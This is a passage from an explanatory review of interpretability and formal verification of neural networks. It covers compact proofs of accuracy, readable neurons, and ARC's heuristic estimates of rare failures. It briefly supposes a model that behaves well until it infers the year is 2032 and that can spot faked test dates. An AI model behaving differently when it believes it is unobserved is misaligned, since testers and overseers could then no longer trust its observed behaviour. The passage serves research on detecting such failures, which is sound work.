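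These proofs establish a correspondence between the circuit and the network only near the pictures in one batch, and another batch may need a different circuit. They also identify which components matter but not what those components do. Because the verifier has to handle the network and the circuit together, the method cannot be used on networks that are already too large to verify. So far, this work has contributed more to explaining networks than to certifying them.

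### Training networks to be simpler

Developers could instead train a network whose circuits are easy to read. Bricken and colleagues tried this by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time, and concluded that it doesn't work for language models. They give an example with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, the one that fires in two situations, even though there is no superposition.

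In November 2025 OpenAI reported better results from training small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One of the resulting circuits closes a quotation in computer code. Early neurons detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention step copies that information to the end of the quotation, where the model predicts the matching mark. At a given size, more zeros made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but OpenAI had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

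### Reading individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders and sparse models both rest on the assumption that the neurons of an ordinary network are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this assumption is mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition.

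The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

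Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the odd combinations that neurons detect arise when a neuron's job expands during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

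Three other studies support parts of this view:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
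- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since a neuron might add one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next. Shone and Dunlap's example is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone looking only at what activates this neuron would see two unrelated subjects, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

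Not everyone accepts Cammarata's conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

### From neurons to the whole network

Cammarata and Hilton could both be largely right, because a network can have readable parts and still be far too large to explain briefly. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable even though it is spread across many neurons.

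Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested how many neurons 23 open models from several families need to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

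If each of those 286,000 neurons took ten words to describe, an account of how the model chose one token would be nearly three million words long. It would still leave out the attention steps and the reasons each neuron fired. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's argument fairly well. The late-2026 findings make it much more plausible that people, or AI agents working for them, can read the entries in such an account, but they provide little evidence that the whole account can be short.

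Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes such a change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports one at Anthropic. Lindsey's main reason is that AI companies need help now with detecting and investigating misbehavior, so Anthropic's decision is weak evidence about whether complete explanations are possible.

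The measurements on neurons are also averages over ordinary text. If removing most of the weak activations barely changes the average loss, an explanation that ignores them describes typical behavior well. But a certificate has to account for the input on which those activations matter most, and nobody has measured their effect on it.

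## Proofs that use an explanation of the network

With a very small network, researchers can run every possible input and compare what an explanation proves with what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They worked out the algorithm that the transformers had learned and used it to prove lower bounds on each transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The proofs took far less computation than trying every input, but the shortest ones gave much weaker bounds.

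Most of the certificates described so far concern inputs near a single picture. Here the specification covers every valid input, and the certificate proves that the network is right on at least a certain share of them.

### What the networks had learned

Each network has one attention step and no layers of neurons. The attention step gives the four numbers weights that add up to one, then uses these weights to average the information about the numbers. The network turns this average into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, and the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.92% on that full set.

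Gross and colleagues found the same two-step method in every network. First, the network gives larger numbers more attention, with each number getting about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. It then copies what it attends to. Full attention to 50, for example, puts the score for 50 about 22 points above the average of the other scores. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. The last number also affects the scores through a connection that bypasses attention, but typically by only about 2.5 points.

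These averages show which sequences are difficult. In (50, 10, 35, 20), the 50 gets nearly all the attention. In (50, 49, 49, 49), it gets 53% and the three 49s share the other 47%. The score for 50 is then only about 1.5 points ahead (0.07 × 22), and the direct connection from the last number could cancel that lead. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

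### How understanding merges cases

Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a single mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Brute force gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies in all, most of which take far fewer operations than brute force.

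The first saving is possible because the network averages over the numbers it attends to. In the earlier example, (50, 10, 35, 20), the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must answer correctly on this sequence if it does so on certain simpler ones. These have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value from the original, as in (50, 10, 10, 20) and (50, 35, 35, 20). The program therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. Since order hardly matters, the program can also assume the worst order in each case, which weakens the guarantee only slightly. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic, after the exponent. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average with about 2²⁵ operations, one four-millionth of the number brute force needs.

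The next reduction in computation relies on attention weights rising steeply with the size of the number. If the largest number is 50, numbers well below it get so little weight that it hardly matters which ones they are. The program can treat them all as one case and assume that copying any of them does as much damage as the worst of them could. It then goes through pairs of numbers instead of triples, but it has to count the network as wrong whenever another number is too close to the largest. If a program did this for every sequence that contains a number one to five below its largest, it would count the network as wrong on 28% of all sequences. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with about 2²¹ operations.

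Working with pairs also means bounding each term of a sum separately, which can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a margin is f + g. In the first case f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1, and in the second f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. The margin is never below 9, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it takes f from the second case and g from the first. Moving the average of g in each case (0 or 10) into f fixes this. Then f is always 10, the rest of g is at least −1, and the bound is 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9%.

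| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | Attention averages, and order hardly matters | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get very little weight | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | Attention depends almost entirely on size | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

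The last two proofs should need less work as networks grow, but on networks this small the saving doesn't show.

Longer inputs make the advantage over brute force much larger. For a network that picks the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

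Gross and colleagues point out that the same cases also give a bound for any other mix of valid sequences, including one an attacker picks. But that bound is zero if the attacker sends only sequences from cases the proof failed to settle.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means fixing the rest of the network at zero or some other constant. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a stricter version of this test, in which every unexplained part takes its worst possible value. A lower bound has to hold for whatever value each part actually has, so a proof that doesn't establish that value must allow for the worst one.

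The two tests can give very different results. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by the usual standard that part does nothing. A proof still has to allow for the order of numbers in which that part does the most damage.

Gross discussed this difficulty with Daniel Filan in a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. He compared it to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to describe the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, even though some poisons kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers put little effort into the second task, but it takes up nearly all the work in these proofs. Checking that the idealized algorithm gives the right answer takes little computation, and almost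 every operation goes into bounding the difference between that algorithm and the actual network.

### Structureless noise

The attention scores show how a very small difference can ruin a bound. They form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the network may attend to. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values measure how strong each pattern is. In these networks the first singular value is about 7,800. Its pattern is the one already described, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to and are nearly the same in every row. The second is about 13, some 600 times smaller.

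A proof can't simply keep the first pattern and ignore the rest, because attention depends on differences between scores, and these are small. After the network's usual scaling (division by √32), the scores of neighboring numbers differ by only about 1.24. If a proof uses only the fact that no other pattern is stronger than 13, it must allow the remainder to change the difference between two scores by as much as 13 × √2 ÷ √32, or about 3.3. That is enough to give a number two below the largest a higher score than the largest. The networks' accuracy shows that this rarely happens, but the singular values alone don't rule it out. A proof that relied on them for the attention scores guaranteed 28.4%. A more careful limit on how much the remainder can vary within a row raised this to the 67.5% in the table.

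Even finding the remainder takes computation, because the table of scores is the product of four smaller matrices. A proof could use less computation by simplifying each of the four separately and bounding how the errors combine. Each entry in the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. If the four matrices contained random entries of +1 and −1, most of these terms would cancel, and a typical sum would have a magnitude of about √32,768, or 181. A proof that used only the sizes of the entries would have to allow for a magnitude of 32,768.

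When Gross and colleagues simplified the trained networks' matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. Better inequalities raised the guaranteed accuracy to only 31.6%.

They call this kind of remainder structureless noise. It looks random and has little effect, but a proof has to allow for it as if it had been chosen to cause harm. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

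In a one-layer network, multiplying out the matrices avoids much of the problem and takes little compute. Gross told Filan that this would also be feasible for the matrices of large models if there were nothing between them. ReLUs between the matrices make it impossible to multiply them in advance. A proof must then account for how the errors affect each ReLU, which can take as much work as running every input.

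### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues propose using proofs to measure how well someone understands a network. The length of the proof measures compression, and the tightness of the bound measures correspondence. An explanation such as "it returns the largest number" does badly on this measure because it doesn't explain how the weights produce that answer, so it doesn't shorten the proof.

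They also counted how many numbers each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the network as a table of 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained, and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained were generally shorter.

This is only modest evidence for the measure, since the researchers designed the shorter proofs around their explanation. Across all strategies, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because every simplification discards some detail. Comparing different networks under the same strategy is more informative. The closer a network's attention scores came to a single pattern, the higher the guarantee tended to be, with no change in the length of the proof. In the group of strategies with the clearest trend, this closeness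 accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

Some proofs can be short without an explanation of the network. The two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network described earlier has a compact certificate because its developers limited how far each layer can stretch distances. That certificate shows that an answer is stable, and the correct labels come from the test set. For the largest-number task, a proof also has to establish that the answers are correct on untested inputs, and understanding the learned algorithm helps much more with that.

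### Networks with a layer of neurons

The networks that find the largest number contain no ReLUs, which most verifiers struggle with. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. These networks correctly add any two whole numbers from 0 to 58 as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and averages the two points. The average lies at half the sum of the two angles. The neurons double that angle to get the angle of the sum. Angles a full turn apart are the same, so the sum wraps around as clock arithmetic requires. The network then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches. It does this on several circles at once, each with a different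 ratio of angle to number.

Nobody had explained how the neurons double an angle. Researchers had only confirmed it by running every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and favors answers at twice that angle. Write s for half the sum of the two input angles and t for the angle of a possible answer. Adding up the neurons then approximates the integral

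∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

where φ goes once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when t equals 2s, the angle of the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the approximations that students learn before calculus.

This explanation leads to a short proof. The relevant curve never rises or falls faster than 2 units per unit of φ, which limits how much each rectangle's area can differ from the true area under the curve. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons, and the total is a limit that holds for every pair of numbers at once.

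In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proved limits on the error were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, where a limit of 100% would be vacuous. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. The proof therefore establishes something about every input, but it is more than ten times too pessimistic, and it covers the output of the neurons without showing that the final sums are right. Most of the gap comes from rectangles that are too high in one place and too low in another. These errors largely cancel, but the researchers knew of no way to prove it without a lot of computation. Gross, a co-author, told Filan that obstacles to shortening a proof had repeatedly turned out to be things the researchers didn't understand, and gave these rectangles as an example.

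Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Given any pair, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Two groups had already published different accounts of how such networks work.

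Wu and colleagues found a symmetry missing from both accounts. In an idealized version of the network, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the correct one. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs, so one run is enough to find it. The rest of the proof bounds the distance between the idealized network and the real one. If that distance is smaller than the margin, the real network is also correct.

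The researchers trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. On the 55 networks without a known departure, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

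One of the earlier explanations, that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. It is correct about the individual neurons, but it leaves so many weights undetermined that the worst case is always failure. Experiments that interfere with parts of a network had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that this explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction as before.

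A vacuous bound doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may use more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. A tight bound is much stronger evidence, since it can't occur unless the network behaves as proved.

### A general recipe

Each of these proofs required researchers to study one task in detail. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a recipe that could in principle work for any model. It starts from a crosscoder, with its single set of features for many layers. The proof first calculates how well the model would do if the crosscoder's description of the last layer were exact. It then bounds how far the real activations can be from that description, one layer at a time:

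error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, so errors can multiply from layer to layer.

The new error comes mainly from interactions between features. A proof saves work if it can pass each feature through a layer separately, because there are far fewer features than inputs. But a ReLU's output for several features together can differ from the sum of its outputs for each one. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron's output is ReLU(1) = 1, while treating the features separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. The recipe keeps only the largest contribution at each neuron and counts all the others as error.

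The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. Training new crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the dominant feature raised its share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80% increased the loss by 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the loss by 25%. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant features in the middle layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

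The penalty simplifies the description without changing the model, so stronger penalties make the description match the model less closely. At the setting that gave the 80% share, the full reconstruction of the middle layer lost half its fidelity.

The resulting bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. The method still lacks a worked-out error term for attention, and errors from each layer feed into the next. The crosscoder also reconstructs some layers badly. It scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the real activations and 0 means it works no better than replacing them with zeros.

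It isn't clear that the recipe would save computation either. In 2025, while the work was at an early stage, Gross estimated that the main computation in such a proof would equal one run of the model multiplied by the square of the number of features. For the 1,536 features used here, that is about 2.4 million runs. Gross conceded to Filan that for a language model, the proof might take no less computation than brute force on the training data.

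### Proofs written by AI

These proofs take a lot of tedious work, but AI can now do much of it. Gross told Filan in 2025 that leading models could already more or less write the long but simple proofs that a program behaves as intended, especially when a proof checker reported their mistakes. AI agents have since begun to produce large formal proofs in days. Bounding a network's error terms is also mostly long, routine work, so the effort of writing these proofs is unlikely to remain a serious obstacle.

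Proofs are also a good way for people to check an AI's work on interpretability. It is hard to know how far to trust an AI's description of what a neuron does, but if the AI turns its explanation into a proof, a program can check every step, and the proof's length and bound show how much the explanation accounts for. Gross sees this as a reason to pursue compact proofs, because a powerful AI asked for one cannot succeed by producing something that merely looks right.

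But writing proofs faster doesn't stop error terms from growing, because the errors depend on the network and on the facts about it that the proof uses. An AI might discover why the rectangles in the modular addition networks cancel so well, which would improve the bound. If errors in a large network cancel for no reason short enough to write down, no short proof exists for an AI to find. The existing experiments, all on small networks, don't show which case is more common.

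In 2025, Gross was pessimistic about proofs for large models as companies deploy them. Gross expected at most a proof that runs the model on nearly every input and merges a few inputs that are almost identical, such as two spellings of a word that differ only in capitalization. Any deeper explanation available at the time would probably have made the bound vacuous.

Gross saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change the model. Further training could suppress noise that serves no purpose. Interference from circuits that do useful work elsewhere is harder to handle, because developers can't simply remove it. They might instead have to arrange the network's features systematically, so that a proof can bound their overlap without comparing every pair.

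For critical systems, Gross would usually prefer to prove something about an AI's output. A general model could write a small program for the job, and the proof would cover only that program. Filan objected that people still land aircraft and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written programs that do it as well, so some important jobs may need a large and messy system. Gross accepted that this was possible and suggested that developers should then first simplify the system and have an AI rebuild it on the same principles in a form that is easier to prove things about.

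Gross and colleagues also suggest giving up the worst case, and estimating what the unexplained parts of a network typically do.

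## Estimates that replace proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to keep powerful AI systems from acting against human intentions. Its main project is estimating what a network typically does, instead of bounding the worst it could do. ARC supported the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs, but it doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. The main reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to rule out structure that probably isn't there.

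### Proving that nothing is there

About a tenth of the known digits of π are zeros. Mathematicians expect the same proportion in the whole expansion because they see no reason why π should favor any digit, but as of 2025 nobody had proved it. A proof would have to rule out every pattern in the uncomputed digits that might make zeros more or less common.

Similarly, nobody knows a short proof that no 128-bit input to the hash function SHA-256 produces a particular 256-bit string. But if we treat the outputs as random, the chance that any of these inputs does is only about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

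ARC wants to reason about neural networks using heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by treating the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. ARC calls this default assumption the presumption of independence. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, the estimate may change when someone points out more structure.

Interpretability researchers already use informal estimates in place of proofs. In one image classifier, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, and researchers conclude from the weights between them that the earlier neuron drives the later one. A proof would have to rule out any other neuron that cancels this effect, whereas researchers assume there is no such neuron if they see no sign of one.

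The two standards can give very different numbers. For example, the sum in the previous section had a worst case about 181 times its typical size. ARC has published a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

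### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by how surprising a network's behavior remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and 20 heads in a row carry 20 bits.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the details that happened to fit for no stated reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior would be if we knew only the explanation. The first corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound, but both surprises are measured in bits, so we can add them.

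ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines them in a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half combines the same inputs in another such tree, and a final gate joins the two halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

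Suppose we notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits, and the total drops to 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Wherever an original input enters the top half through a NOT gate, it enters the bottom half without one, and vice versa. In the later layers, the NOT gates of the two halves match. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding connections. The inputs reach the two halves with opposite values, a correlation of −1. This correlation is preserved if corresponding gates in the two halves are of different types, one AND and one OR, and disappears if they are of the same type. Without knowing the types, we expect it to halve at each of the three layers of gates, which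 leaves −0.125 at the final OR. The chance of TRUE rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total becomes 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

That is almost no improvement, but it prepares for the last step. Every AND in the top half has an OR in the same place in the bottom half, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. This means one of the two is always true, which leaves no remaining surprise.

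| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last of the three explanations is a proof. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding its negation, so there is nothing more to find unless something arose by chance.

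Surprise accounting also suggests when to accept an explanation that compresses very little. If a network has memorized a list of unrelated facts, and no explanation has a lower total surprise than a table of those facts, then the table is good enough. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons may be like this.

### Matching what sampling can do

Measuring an explanation in bits of surprise doesn't show what the explanation is useful for. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that ARC had always found it confusing to explain why its formal requirements were necessary. ARC now judges an explanation by how well it helps predict a network's average output, and compares that prediction with one from random sampling.

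ARC's *Competing with sampling* set out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, in 2025. The conjecture is that whatever we can estimate by running a network on random inputs, we could estimate at least as well from its weights and a suitable explanation, using about the same amount of computation.

To state this exactly, suppose we run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. For a network that returns 0 and 1 equally often, V is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005. Write ε² for 1/N. The principle holds that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation at most proportional in length to the weights, such that for every ε

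running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run
average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance

If the question were always the same, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an extra input, called the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts, because a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition, but roughly this rules out assuming that unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. We try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the other 924. If the network does return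 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator can't return 1 without that explanation.

ARC uses an example to show why such a cautious method might keep up with sampling. By a simple heuristic argument, a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the outputs were unrelated, a gap that large across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Different gates may reuse the same inputs, which makes their values correlated, and an explanation can record that. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then records which bits matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it assumes half of the rest give 1, and its estimate is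 slightly more accurate than sampling.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because of cases like the last one. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure.

An explanation also has to be found before it can be used. In a version called "train and explain", a second program builds the explanation as the weights change during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

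### Failures too rare to sample

The gains could be largest for rare failures. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, but ARC points out that about three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. Estimating each one to within about 10% would take around 10⁸ runs.

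The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they share a cause, they could all hold for one in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated.

Rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester could feed it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies, such as an unlikely president. With a good estimator, the tester would only have to randomize such details, so that a convincing combination has some small chance of occurring. If three neurons each respond to a different detail, the estimator could predict what the model does when all three fire, even if nobody has found an input that triggers them all.

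Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested simpler methods on language models with one to four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a particular word, such as "tree", would be the model's top prediction, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each could use as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internal activations split each set of activations into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and considered every combination of parts from different runs. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling gave the best results. Importance sampling works without an explanation of the network, by trying inputs that make the event more likely and then correcting for having favored them.

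### Does every coincidence have a reason?

ARC's plans depend on explanations existing. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, Neyman would expect that someone could explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

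Neyman turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs (2²⁰) that end in ten zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If none does, there is presumably a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

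The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program for which every circuit with the property has a short explanation that the program accepts, while 99% of random circuits have no explanation that it accepts. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which is probably false. Neyman's version avoids this equivalence by letting the program make mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first ten bits unchanged and scrambles the other twenty with no discernible pattern. Only 1,024 cases matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. In about 37% of such circuits, none of the cases does, so the circuit has the property by chance. The program must accept all of these circuits, and since there is no other structure to distinguish them, it will also accept some that lack the property.

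The conjecture therefore implies that short explanations exist where short proofs probably don't, but these explanations don't provide certainty. The conjecture is also unproven, and Neyman writes that if it turns out to be false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

### Random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) considers networks of ordinary layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with random weights and random inputs. It gives an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

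A very small network shows the idea. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output averages 0.399σ. So h₁ and h₂ each average 0.399, and a similar formula gives each a variance of 0.341. Their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. Treating the difference as another bell curve gives an average output of 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because h₁ − h₂ does not follow a bell curve; for example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

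Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. The estimates are more accurate in wide random networks, because each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related numbers, and the distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ.

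For a network of width n and fixed depth, and a sufficiently small target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that at width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with fewer than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. However, they often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

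The rare-event results are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and allowed the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for some events about 100 times rarer than that.

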